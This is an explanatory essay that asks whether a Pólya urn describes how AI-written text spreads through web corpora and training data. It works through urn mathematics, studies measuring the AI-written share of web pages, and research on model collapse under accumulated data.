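# Does a Pólya urn describe how AI-generated text spreads and settles in training corpora?

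## What a Pólya urn is and how model-written text returns to training data

A Pólya urn is a process from probability theory in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn of coloured balls, then returns it with another ball of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more common, and so more likely to be drawn again. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to have a similar effect on written text. A model learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of text taken mostly from the web. People publish some of the text it writes, and the next model learns from a web that contains it. If the first model favoured a phrase, that phrase is now a little more common, and the second model will use it a little more.

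The comparison is appealing because mathematicians have understood the urn for a century and its predictions are precise. The proportions of the colours fluctuate at first, then settle at a value that nobody could have known in advance. A second urn with the same starting balls settles at a different value. If text behaves this way, some of the wording and claims that later readers and models inherit will result from chance events in the first years of machine writing. If it does not, the mix of text on the web depends on things that people can measure and perhaps change, such as how much humans keep writing and which pages a filter lets through.

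Researchers have applied the urn to a feedback loop in software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) used a series of urns to model programs that send officers to districts based on crime records, which the officers then add to. In the study of language, *A Polya Urn Document Language Model for Improved Information Retrieval* (2015) used the urn on a smaller scale, to describe how words recur within a single document.

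### The urn, draw by draw

Eggenberger and Pólya published the urn in 1923. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), Pólya wanted it partly to model the spread of infectious disease. The urn starts with two balls of different colours, such as white and black.

The first draw is white with probability 1/2. If white comes up, the urn holds two white balls and one black, so the next draw is white with probability 2/3. Two whites in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and by symmetry so do two blacks. One ball of each colour, in either order, has probability 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3. So after two draws the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three white balls, whereas two tosses of a fair coin give a mixed result half the time. After three draws the four possible counts have probability 1/4 each. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal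 of the Probabilist’s Urn*, shows by direct calculation that after n draws all n + 1 possible counts are equally likely. The share of white balls therefore doesn't concentrate around one half as the number of draws grows, unlike the share of heads in repeated tosses of a fair coin.

Even so, the share of white balls has no tendency to rise or fall, because a larger share makes another white ball more likely only by enough to keep the expected share constant. If the urn holds n balls and a share x of them is white, the next ball added is white with probability x, which raises the share by (1 − x)/(n + 1), and black with probability 1 − x, which lowers it by x/(n + 1). Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale.

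The same arithmetic partly explains why the share settles. Both changes have n + 1 in the denominator, so one draw can move the share by several percentage points in an urn of ten balls, but by no more than one part in a million in an urn of a million. A general theorem guarantees that a martingale confined to a fixed range converges with probability 1, and the share is always between 0 and 1.

The share at which an urn settles is random. If the urn starts with a white balls and b black ones, the limiting share of white balls has a Beta(a, b) distribution, with density at x proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1). For one ball of each colour the density is flat, so every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and in one run out of five a single colour ends with more than 90 per cent of the urn. Pemantle remarks that people from outside probability theory often need a long explanation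 before they accept that each urn converges to a random limit.

Suppose we pick a number Θ at random between 0 and 1, then add a white ball with probability Θ at every step, regardless of what the urn contains. This procedure produces the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as the urn that starts with one ball of each colour, and Mailler gives the proof as a classic exercise. Early luck decides the final share of white balls in the original urn, whereas Θ sets it from the start in the second procedure. Someone who watches a single urn without knowing Θ cannot tell which procedure is being used.

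*Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records (2023)* proves more generally that for any model in which things succeed through fixed merit, there is another in which they succeed through early advantage, and both predict the same histories. If a phrase on the web climbs to 70 per cent of its niche and stays there, researchers cannot tell from the record of its climb whether it was lucky or better liked. To find out, they would have to rerun the process from the same start, which they cannot do with the web.

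### How early chance freezes

The Beta distribution also gives how uncertain the final share still is at any moment. If an urn now holds n balls and a share x of them are white, these balls can be treated as a new starting point, so the eventual white share has mean x and standard deviation √(x(1 − x)/(n + 1)). The table applies this to an urn that is 60 per cent white and includes the probability that black finishes with more than half.

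| Balls in the urn | Standard deviation of the eventual share | Probability that black ends up ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | about 25 per cent |
| 100 | 0.05 | about 2 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | less than one in a billion |

Half of the remaining variance in the urn's color proportions arises by the time the urn has doubled in size, and nine tenths by the time it has grown tenfold.

For text, n counts only the relevant passages, not the whole corpus. Under the urn model, a spelling's share will hardly change if it already appears in millions of human-written pages before any model produces text. Early chance can have more effect on things with a short written record, such as the name for a new product or the standard summary of a recent event, where the first ten passages might split six to four.

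If each drawn ball returns with m new ones instead of one, the limiting distribution becomes Beta(a/m, b/m), a case that the online text *Basic Theory* works through. An urn with 600 white balls and 400 black ones that adds 100 at a time therefore has the same limiting distribution as an urn with 6 white and 4 black that adds one at a time. A large seed (the human-written corpus from which the first model learns) stabilizes a proportion only to the extent that it is large compared with the bursts of near-identical text that follow.

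### Lock-in, fixation and the urn function

Economists call this kind of outcome lock-in. Here it means that a share settles at a lasting value, such as 35 or 80 per cent, which is set by early chance and would differ between reruns from the same start. Fixation is the more extreme outcome in which one form reaches 100 per cent.

The economist W. Brian Arthur used "lock-in" for something closer to fixation. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he described an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, all the other drivers choose it too. In his formal model, two technologies each become more attractive as more people adopt them, until every later buyer chooses the leader. He later put the term in the title of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical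 Events* (1989).

The plain urn never loses a colour, because the starting balls stay in it for good, and the Beta distribution gives zero probability to a final share of exactly 0 or 1. By contrast, *RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to explain how models that learn from their own output lose variety. A fair die rolled ten times has about a 16 per cent chance of never showing a 2. If that happens and the die is then re-weighted to match those ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again, because the rolls are now the only record of which numbers are possible.

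Whether a process leads to lock-in, to fixation or to neither depends on how the present share affects the next addition. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, described this with an urn function, f(x), which gives the probability that the next ball is white when the present share of white is x. In the plain urn, f(x) = x. The share tends to rise where f(x) is greater than x and to fall where it is smaller. They proved that for any continuous f the share converges to a point where f(x) = x. If f stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share can settle at such a point when the slope of f there is below 1, but never when the slope is above 1.

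The urn's long-run behaviour depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose that at each step someone draws three balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and then adds one ball of the majority colour. This gives f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, an example that Pemantle works through. At a share of 0.6, the next ball added is white with probability 0.648, so the leading colour tends to extend its lead, and its share eventually goes to 100 per cent. If white is instead added with probability 0.3 at every step, whatever the urn contains, every rerun ends at 30 per cent white regardless of the early draws.

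An urn can also approach fixation without reaching it. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, points out that when one colour has a constant advantage in the draw, its share tends to 100 per cent, but balls of the other colour keep arriving for ever, more and more rarely. A wording in the disadvantaged colour's position would be very hard to find but not extinct.

The plain urn is the boundary case between these behaviours. Its urn function is f(x) = x, so the share can settle at any value and is not drawn towards any particular one. It is also nearly the only such urn equivalent to a coin with a hidden bias. In *Exchangeable Urn Processes*, Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1985) proved that among two-colour urns with an urn function, the probability of a sequence of draws is independent of their order only in the plain urn and two trivial cases: a coin with known odds, and an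 urn where every later ball matches the first one added. If f departs slightly but consistently from the line f(x) = x, the share eventually settles at a definite limit instead of a random one. This may take a very long time, because each new ball moves the share less than the one before, and the urn must multiply in size many times before a slight departure has a noticeable effect.

### How model text gets back into a corpus

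In this comparison, the urn is the corpus, the body of text from which models learn. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a product description, changes a sentence and posts the result. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, picks up the page. A company building a new model takes the crawled pages, removes duplicates and drops those that its filters rate as poor. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next word in the remaining text. After its release, it writes product descriptions too. One such round is a generation, and the text it adds to the corpus is a batch.

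People and software intervene all along this route. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) lists humans who choose which drafts to publish, along with automated ranking, moderation and corpus curation, all of which influence what later models see. Developers also take countermeasures. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) mentions data cleaning, watermarks and policies on synthetic data "or, in some cases, blissful ignorance". Developers deliberately train new models on some model output without first publishing it on the web. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) describes thousands of models that draw on shared corpora and add to them, and criticizes earlier theory for assuming a chain in which each model learns only from the one before.

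Pretraining followed by writing is the step that most resembles drawing a ball. In pretraining, a model adjusts its predictions to the frequencies in its corpus. Riis proves that a learner which minimises the usual measure of prediction error ends up with the corpus's next-word probabilities, or the closest approximation its design allows. If the model then generates text by sampling from those probabilities, each form appears in its output about as often as it did in the corpus.

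Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, expressed the loop as an equation. If a corpus holds k items and x is the share that have a given form, then when the model adds an item, the share becomes x + (Y − x)/(k + 1), where Y is 1 if the new item has that form and 0 otherwise. A Pólya urn follows the same equation. If the model samples from the probabilities it has learned, without sharpening or flattening them, and its training errors average out to zero, the mix drifts only a finite distance from the seed, and a larger seed reduces the drift. They considered these conditions especially unlikely to hold for data on the public web.

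### Two shares and four conditions

Two quantities in a corpus could correspond to the share of white balls, and either can change without the other. The AI-written share is the fraction of the text that models wrote, whatever it says. If models wrote 300 of 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI-written share is 30 per cent. The variant share is the fraction of relevant passages that use one wording, claim or style rather than an alternative, whoever wrote them. If 600 of 1,000 passages about electronic mail spell the word "email" and 400 spell it "e-mail", the variant share of "email" is 60 per cent.

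The urn fits the variant share much better than the AI-written share. A model that has learned from those 1,000 passages will write "email" about six times in ten, and each time it adds another ball of the colour it drew. But when a model imitates a review that a person wrote, the result is a model-written review, so a "human" draw adds an "AI" ball. The probability that the next review comes from a model depends on how much people and models publish, and there is no evident reason for it to equal the current AI-written share. A share in a Pólya urn is also a martingale, so it has no expected trend. This is hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, that AI text among top-ranked search results grew about fourfold between 2023 and 2025.

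Even for the variant share, the plain urn holds only under four conditions:

- Old items stay. Nobody takes balls out, so the early ones go on counting for ever. In a corpus this means accumulation, where developers keep all earlier text and add each new batch to it. Under replacement they discard some or all of the old text, and a form can vanish in the way the 2 vanished from the die.
- Draws are proportional. A form with 60 per cent of the passages must have a 60 per cent chance of being the next one added. A filter that prefers common phrasing breaks this condition, as does a model that writes cautiously and picks the likeliest word more often than its own probabilities warrant.
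- Draws are independent given the share. Once the present share is known, nothing else about the past or about the rest of the batch alters the odds for the next item. A chatbot that hits on one phrasing and repeats it in a million replies has made something closer to one draw with a million copies.
- Nothing comes from outside. Every new ball copies a ball that is already in the urn. People who write without consulting a model, or who coin a term that no model has seen, add balls whose colour owes nothing to the draw.

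## The view that inflow, not early chance, sets the AI-written share

If the colour of a ball stands for who wrote an item, models add an "AI" ball at every draw, even when they imitate a human text, so the number of human items never grows. Suppose the seed holds 1,000 hotel reviews by people, and models add 1,000 more in each generation while nobody else writes. The AI-written share rises to 50 per cent, then 67, then 75, and continues towards 100. Every rerun gives the same shares, because chance does not affect who writes the new reviews.

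An urn is triangular when one colour can produce another but not the other way round. Janson (2024), in *Almost Sure and Moment Convergence for Triangular Pólya Urns*, proved how fast each colour grows in a very wide class of such urns. Suppose that each new text responds to an old one drawn at random. People write half of the responses to human texts and models write the other half, while AI texts lead only to more AI texts. Under Janson's theorem, the amount of human text then grows as the square root of the size of the corpus. When the corpus grows a hundredfold, human text grows about tenfold, so its share falls to about a tenth of its earlier level. Early chance permanently affects the amount of human text, and one rerun may end up with twice as much as another, but the AI-written share tends to 100 per cent in both.

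### How new text sets the share

In practice, people also write text that doesn't depend on a draw from the corpus. Let a be the fraction of each year's new text that models write, so that the human inflow is 1 − a. If a share x of the corpus is AI-written at the start of a year, and the corpus grows by a fraction g, the share at the end is (x + ga)/(1 + g). Subtracting a from this shows that the distance between the share and a shrinks by a factor of 1 + g every year, so the share tends to a wherever it starts. The urn function is flat in this case, because the chance that a model writes the next item does not depend on what the corpus already holds.

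In an example with invented numbers, a stock of text is 10 per cent AI-written and grows by 25 per cent a year, and models write half of the new text. After one year the AI-written share is (0.10 + 0.125)/1.25 = 18 per cent. It rises to 24 and then 30 per cent over the next two years, and eventually approaches 50 per cent. A second stock with the same inflows starts at 30 per cent and rises to 34, 37 and 40 per cent over the same three years. The gap between the two stocks shrinks from 20 points to about 2 after ten years.

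The rule also works for a web where old pages disappear, if it is stated in terms of turnover, the fraction of the stock at the end of the year that is new. In the illustration, turnover is 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent. Each year the AI-written share rises by turnover multiplied by the gap between a and x, so the first rise is 20 per cent of 40 points, or 8 points. Deleting human and AI text at the same rate raises turnover, so the gap closes faster. If a itself changes, the share follows with a delay.

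### What researchers have measured

Some studies estimate the stock, meaning everything on the web at a given date, and others estimate the flow of new text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI writing on 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the figure for pages in all languages at about 24 per cent in August 2026. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured the flow, and estimated that models wrote or helped to write 35 per cent of new websites by mid-2025. The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), which puts the AI share of new articles at about half since early 2025. Graphite,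 a marketing firm that advises companies on search traffic, has a commercial interest in the subject but has released its classifications.

All four studies rely on detectors, programs that use patterns in a text to classify it as human-written or AI-written. A false positive is a human text that the detector flags, and a false negative is an AI text that it misses. Three of the studies draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text in training corpora.

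| Study | Sample | Detector and errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, January 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram; about 1 per cent false positives; no correction for errors | 10 per cent of all pages; 35 per cent of dated pages from after ChatGPT's release |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, January 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars; correction for both kinds of error | 24 per cent of all pages; 33 per cent of English-only pages |
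| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages at their first capture by the Internet Archive, 33 monthly samples, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3; no errors on test texts of more than 50 words; no correction | About 35 per cent of new websites |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles in Common Crawl with dates from January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero; 1.4 to 1.8 per cent false positives, 0.1 to 2 per cent false negatives | 36 per cent a year after ChatGPT's release, 48 per cent after two years, 50 per cent in early 2026 |

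Stock and flow figures differ mainly because the stock includes decades of pages from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Pew study shows this within a single snapshot, where the AI-written share is 10 per cent for all pages and 35 per cent for pages newer than ChatGPT. Assuming 1 per cent of the older pages are wrongly flagged as AI-written, the two shares are consistent if about a quarter of the snapshot is newer than ChatGPT. This is only a rough check because, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and they are not a random subset.

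The Pew researchers point out that their 35 per cent agrees with the figure from Dolezal and colleagues. The match is partly a coincidence. The Pew figure averages over more than three and a half years of pages, including those from early 2023, when AI text was still rare, while the Dolezal figure describes what was new in mid-2025. Graphite's figure for mid-2025 is higher, probably because it covers only articles whose code identifies them to search engines as articles. Publishers who want search traffic have the most reason to add that code.

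The gap between two studies of the stock is harder to explain. Both used the same archive and the same main detector, but for English pages the Pew study arrived at 10 per cent and Visokay and colleagues at 33. At Visokay and colleagues' settings, the detector caught about 72 per cent of fully AI-written English test texts. Dividing 10 by 0.72 gives only 14, so missed text accounts for a small part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about four in ten captures, and set the detector to flag more readily. It flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1 per cent in the Pew study, and they corrected for this statistically. Their estimate for other languages is 17 per cent, which depends heavily on the correction because the detector caught only 36 per cent of non-English AI texts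 in tests.

The AI-written share of the stock is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, but both studies show it rising steeply, which a plain urn could not produce. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share rose by about 22 percentage points from about 2 per cent in December 2021. Each snapshot holds more than a billion pages long enough to test. If a plain urn starts with a billion balls and an AI-written share of 2 per cent, the standard deviation of the eventual share is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Even if text arrived in bursts of a million identical pages, the standard deviation would be under half a point.

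### Does the inflow account fit the numbers?

The rise has also sped up. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI-written share of English-only pages grew by 6.7 points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 10.8 points a year after that. These estimates allow a rough test of the inflow account if Graphite's articles stand in for all new English text. In the first period, models wrote on average about 35 per cent of new articles, while the AI-written share of existing pages averaged about 9 per cent. In the second period, the figures were about 50 and 24 per cent. The gap was 26 points in both periods, so with constant turnover the share of existing pages should have risen equally fast in both. It rose about 60 per cent faster in the second.

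So the simplest version of the account, which assumes constant turnover and a plateau across all new text, is wrong. The AI fraction may still be climbing for shop pages, company sites and other pages that are not articles. Or owners may be revising old pages with chatbots, which would raise the measured share because Visokay and colleagues count AI-edited text. Turnover may also have increased, since AI makes pages easy to produce.

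*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026), a study of websites whose prose is mostly AI-written, provides some evidence for faster turnover. Among sites that appeared in Bing's search results and were active before ChatGPT's release, the mostly AI-written ones had a median of 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after the release as before. For the other sites, the ratio was 0.7.

Where AI text appears also suggests that incentives determine the inflow. According to Visokay and colleagues, the AI-written share in August 2026 was about 30 per cent on .com domains and about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov domains. It was 11.6 per cent on the most central sites and 27.5 per cent on those with the fewest important links to them, such as the sites of roofing contractors and dog walkers. Most of these differences remain after adjusting for language and page length. In Common Crawl, He and colleagues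 found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 80 per cent of AI-dominated sites and 60 per cent of the others. Differences in costs and reputation, unlike an urn with no outside influence, give a reason to expect less AI text on government sites than on roofers' sites.

### If the existing share affects new text

A defender of the urn can reply that a may depend on x. If people publish less as AI text fills the web, because fewer readers find their work or they see no point in competing, then a rises with x. The urn function is then no longer flat, and it can cross the line f(x) = x more than once if it is steep enough somewhere.

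For example, suppose models write 30 per cent of new text when the AI-written share of the stock is below 40 per cent, and 80 per cent when it is above 60 per cent, because many people have given up writing. Between those two points, the models' share of new text rises in a straight line. The AI-written share of the stock then has two stable levels, 30 and 80 per cent, with a tipping point at about 47 per cent. Two webs with identical rules could stay at different levels permanently, depending on which side of the tipping point they started.

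Search engines could also produce several stable levels if they get worse at telling AI pages from human ones as AI text becomes common, because each additional AI page would then make the next one more profitable. If they instead demote AI pages by a constant amount, a is lower but still doesn't depend on x. If they demote AI pages more severely as those pages multiply, a falls as x rises, and a falling curve crosses the line only once.

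Even if the AI-written share has two stable levels, the kind of chance found in a Pólya urn would be unlikely to determine which one the whole web reaches, because random variation averages out over a billion pages. A large event, such as a new product, a change in search ranking or a law, could push the web past the tipping point. In a forum with a few hundred posts, random variation could be enough to do this.

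*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) models a shared archive, such as Wikipedia, with this kind of feedback. People add text at a rate that depends on their skill. AI text arrives in proportion to how often people query a language model, and a gate representing moderators admits some of it. Old items drop out at a constant rate. Poor AI text lowers the quality of the archive, so people learn less from it, and less skilled people write less and query the model more. In numerical experiments, the archive grows healthily under some settings, while under others AI additions overtake human ones or the system oscillates. Because these outcomes come from different settings, such as a stricter or laxer gate, they don't show lock-in, which would require different outcomes under the same settings.

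They also fitted the model to Wikipedia's record before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that AI additions had risen while human inflow had fallen. Feedback from x to a would produce this pattern, but there is a simpler possible cause. People who get their answers from a chatbot may stop visiting Wikipedia, and so stop editing it, however little AI text it contains. The same cause could explain the drop to 0.7 times the earlier rate at the other sites that He and colleagues examined. Dolezal and colleagues write of AI text "crowding out" human involvement, but they measured shares, and a share of 35 per cent could equally mean that people write as much as ever and models add more on top. Better evidence of feedback would be a larger fall in human writing on the subjects where AI text spread first, after allowing for changes in what readers want, but none of these studies tested for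 this.

The evidence on search is mixed. Graphite reports from a separate study that AI articles mostly do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. He et al. sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing in 2025 and found little sign of demotion. The median rank of AI-dominated sites was 12, against 11 for the rest, and 44 per cent of queries had at least one such site in the top ten. The argument for several levels requires the treatment of AI pages to change as they become more common, and neither result shows whether it does.

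*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) examines how publishers and readers respond to each other. Low-quality content can come to dominate in this model, but the paper concludes that lasting quality depends less on initial conditions than on whether readers can tell good content from bad and whether good work is rewarded. The model concerns quality rather than authorship, so it applies to the AI-written share only by analogy.

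### Why one plateau cannot show lock-in

In Graphite's data, the AI share of new articles stayed close to 50 per cent for five quarters, from early 2025 to early 2026. This is a share of the flow, whereas the contents of an urn correspond to the stock, where the AI share was still rising in August 2026. The plateau therefore doesn't show an urn settling, although it resembles the share in an urn that has wandered and then settled. A constant flow is the starting assumption of the inflow account.

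Graphite guesses that publishers found that AI articles do badly in search and stopped increasing their output. Everyone with a use for cheap articles may also have adopted the tools by then. Either way, a would settle at a level that depends on costs and rewards, so a rerun of history with the same costs and rewards would reach the same level.

The plateau could also appear because detectors miss text from newer models. He and colleagues saw the share of AI-dominated sites among newly archived ones climb to 25 per cent in the first half of 2025 and then dip, and they suspect that missed text explains the dip. In September 2026 they generated 67 new sites with the website builder Wix. Their method, which uses the free detector Binoculars, recognized none as AI-written, but it recognized all 67 when they used Pangram's commercial detector instead. Missed text is less likely to explain Graphite's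 figures, since Pangram is one of its three detectors and all three show a similar trend. Graphite also tested the detectors on articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and none missed more than 5 per cent of any model's articles. However, it did not test model-drafted articles that a person had then edited, and publishers may have shifted towards those.

Only repeated runs of the web's history could show that early chance locked in the AI-written share, and there has been just one run. The closest substitutes are comparisons between languages or types of domain. Their AI-written shares do differ, but so do who publishes in them, how much publishing earns and how well models write in them, so early chance need not explain the differences. Most of these shares are also still rising, so they haven't settled.

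A sudden disturbance would be more informative than a longer plateau. Suppose a large hosting company deleted millions of AI pages while the tools, prices and search rules stayed the same. If models kept writing the same fraction of new text, the AI-written share of all text would return to its earlier path, as the inflow account predicts. If people published more because they had less competition, and the AI fraction of new text stayed lower for years, that would be evidence that the existing share matters.

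## The case for the urn when old text is kept

The variant share can behave like an urn even though the AI-written share does not, because a model takes its wording from documents that already exist. The strongest case for this assumes that old text is kept as new text is added, that models write all the new text, and that nobody filters or ranks what they write.

### From training to drawing a ball

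Marchi and colleagues begin with a fixed list of possible model outputs, which may be words, sentences or classes of sentences. Suppose the list has two entries, "email" and "e-mail", and a share x of the k documents in the pool use "email". Training by maximum likelihood adjusts the model to make the documents in the pool as probable as possible. If the model can represent any pair of probabilities, training gives "email" a probability of exactly x.

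A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the model's probabilities when it generates text. At a temperature of 1 they are unchanged, so document k + 1 uses "email" with probability x. Under these assumptions the pool is a Pólya urn, and every theorem about the urn applies to it, including the result that the final share follows a Beta distribution.

Most forms have more than one rival, since writers can summarise a news event in hundreds of ways. We can still follow one wording against all its rivals together, because merging several colours of a Pólya urn into one gives another Pólya urn. The merged colour starts with the total number of balls of the colours it replaces. Franchini uses this property to reduce a model of word repetition with a large vocabulary to an exact two-colour urn.

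Marchi and colleagues relax the stronger assumption of an exact fit, requiring only that the model's probabilities stay close to the pool's proportions. Errors that don't average out then add up. Each new document moves the expected share by the error divided by the size of the pool, and the sum of these movements grows with the logarithm of the pool's size. If a model always wrote "email" one percentage point less often than the pool does, the word's expected share would fall by about 2.3 points each time the pool grew tenfold. Marchi and colleagues compare the urn to a marginally stable system in control engineering, which an arbitrarily small disturbance can destabilise.

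*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) examines maximum likelihood on accumulating data for models more complicated than a pair of probabilities. Under standard assumptions, the models avoid collapse even as the human fraction of the pool shrinks towards zero. The number of samples needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. The paper also constructs models for which maximum likelihood would find the right answer from enough human data, but which collapse arbitrarily quickly once they learn from their own output. It calls these models artificial. This kind of collapse doesn't arise for a single share, where the maximum likelihood estimate is just a count, but a language model is much more like the models in the paper than like a count.

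### Adding text in batches

Developers do not retrain a model after every document. Marchi and colleagues note that their results still hold if a model writes several documents between training runs, as long as that number has a fixed upper limit. A short calculation covers batches of any size.

Suppose a model writes N documents independently, each using the form with probability x, the form's current share of the pool. Once added, the documents make up a fraction d of the pool. If a share y of them use the form, its new share of the pool is (1 − d)x + dy. The average of y is x, so the pool's share is still a martingale. The variance of y is x(1 − x)/N, as for any proportion in N independent draws, so the variance of the new share is d²x(1 − x)/N.

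The quantity x(1 − x) measures how mixed the pool is. It is 0.25 when two forms are level and zero when one of them has the whole pool. Since the average of x stays constant while its variance grows, the average of x(1 − x) must fall by the amount of the added variance. Each batch therefore multiplies it, on average, by

1 − d²/N.

The plain urn is the case N = 1. When the pool grows from n documents to n + 1, the factor is 1 − 1/(n + 1)², and the product of this and all later factors is n/(n + 1). The eventual share therefore has variance x(1 − x)/(n + 1), which matches that of the Beta distribution.

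If all batches are the same size and the seed counts as the first, the pool holds g batches at generation g, so d is 1/g and the factor is 1 − 1/(g²N). An infinite product of such factors stays above zero if the terms subtracted from 1 have a finite sum. Their sum is finite because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals π²/6, or about 1.645. On average, then, the pool never loses all of its mixture. The share settles, as any martingale between 0 and 1 must, but at different values in different reruns, which is lock-in.

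For example, if each batch has 100 documents and a form appears in 30 per cent of human writing, the form's share in a random seed of 100 human documents has a standard deviation of 0.046. This rises towards 0.059 as the generations continue without end. About 61 per cent of the final variance therefore comes from the choice of human documents in the seed, and the rest comes from all the later models combined.

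If every rerun starts from the same seed, with exactly 30 of its 100 documents using the form, the final shares have a standard deviation of 0.037. The first batch of model text accounts for almost 40 per cent of the variance, and the first nine batches for 85 per cent. An urn that starts with the same 100 documents and adds one at a time would have a larger standard deviation, 0.046, because each addition changes the odds for the next. In a batch, a chance run of "email" cannot make another "email" more likely until the next model is trained.

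Faster growth does not destroy the mixture either, as long as the draws are independent. If the seed holds n documents, the terms d²/N always add up to less than 1/n, whatever the batch sizes, so the standard deviation of the eventual share cannot exceed √(x(1 − x)/n). Sidorova (2018), in *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback*, also proved that the eventual share is never exactly 0 or 1, however fast the batches grow.

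### The same sum in research on model collapse

The factor π²/6 is better known from research on model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models that train repeatedly on model output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) combines experiments with a proof for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. In the proof, the first model learns its weights from real data. It then labels a new batch of the same size, with fresh random noise added to each label. The second model learns from both batches together, and the process can repeat for any number of rounds.

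They proved that the weights after n rounds equal the true weights plus a sum of noise terms. The noise from round i counts 1/i as much as the noise from the first, because round i supplies 1/i of the data when it arrives. The expected squared error is therefore the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n², a sum that never exceeds 1.645. If each batch instead replaces the one before, the noise from every round counts in full, and the error after n rounds is n times the first model's.

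*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the result to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, when batches are large. Equivalently, however many generations pass, the latest model is at least as accurate as one trained on about 61 per cent of the original human data.

*Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) gives the version closest to variant shares. Documents fall into any number of categories, and each model copies the frequencies it has seen. The bound on the model's expected squared error is proportional to a sum over batches, where each term is the batch's size divided by the square of the pool's size at that point, which is d²/N in other symbols.

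These three papers present their results as bounds on error, meaning distance from the original human distribution, and not as results about urns. Franchini's review of urn models covers several uses in machine learning, such as prediction from a prompt and recommendation systems, but not models that retrain on their own output. Yet the arithmetic is the same in both lines of research. A bounded error is good news for someone who wants models to keep working, but the error never shrinks back to zero, and it differs from one rerun to another. In the formula of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the noise from the first round has ten times the weight of the noise from the tenth, so early chance matters most, as in an urn.

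*Context Collapse* (2026) makes the connection more explicit by proving that, in the same regression problem with all data kept, the fitted weights are a martingale. It also bounds their accumulated variance by a multiple of the sum of 1/k². A martingale with bounded variance converges, so the weights settle at a random value. Dey and Donoho likewise observe that when a model estimates the spread of its data, keeping old data ensures that the estimate remains a positive random number even after infinitely many generations.

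The sum is finite because old text is kept, and enlarging the dataset without keeping old text works less well. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe a scheme that discards all earlier data but makes the new dataset i times the original size in round i, so that each model is trained on as much data as it would be under accumulation. The error then grows without limit, although only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) proved for a wide class of models that when old data are discarded, the error stays finite only if the size of each dataset grows faster than in proportion to the number of generations.

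A developer might also keep the whole pool but train each model on a random part of it. Dey and Donoho simulated this a million times, with each model training on as many data points as the seed held. The variance seemed to level off above the value for training on everything, but they could not tell whether it was still rising slowly. For a variant's share, the batch calculation implies that the total variance stays finite, because sampling only roughly doubles what each generation contributes. A random sample of N documents adds its own error to the model's probability, with a variance of at most x(1 − x)/N.

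### What a large seed protects

The seeds of real models are far larger than 100 documents. Suppose a seed holds a billion relevant documents, 30 per cent of which use a particular form, and models add more documents one at a time. The form's final share would vary between reruns with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 percentage points, which is too small for anyone to notice.

By contrast, a form that appears in only five of the billion documents has an eventual share with a standard deviation of about 45 per cent of its starting share. It ends with less than half its starting share in roughly one rerun out of nine, and with more than double in about 3 per cent of reruns. For a form that appears in a single document, the standard deviation is 100 per cent of the starting share, and it ends with less than half that share in 39 per cent of reruns.

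For rare forms, this relative spread is close to 1/√c regardless of corpus size, where c is the number of seed documents that contain the form. A form found in five documents has about the same relative spread in a corpus of a billion documents as in a corpus of a million. If models add text in batches of independent documents instead of one document at a time, 1/√c is an upper limit on the spread.

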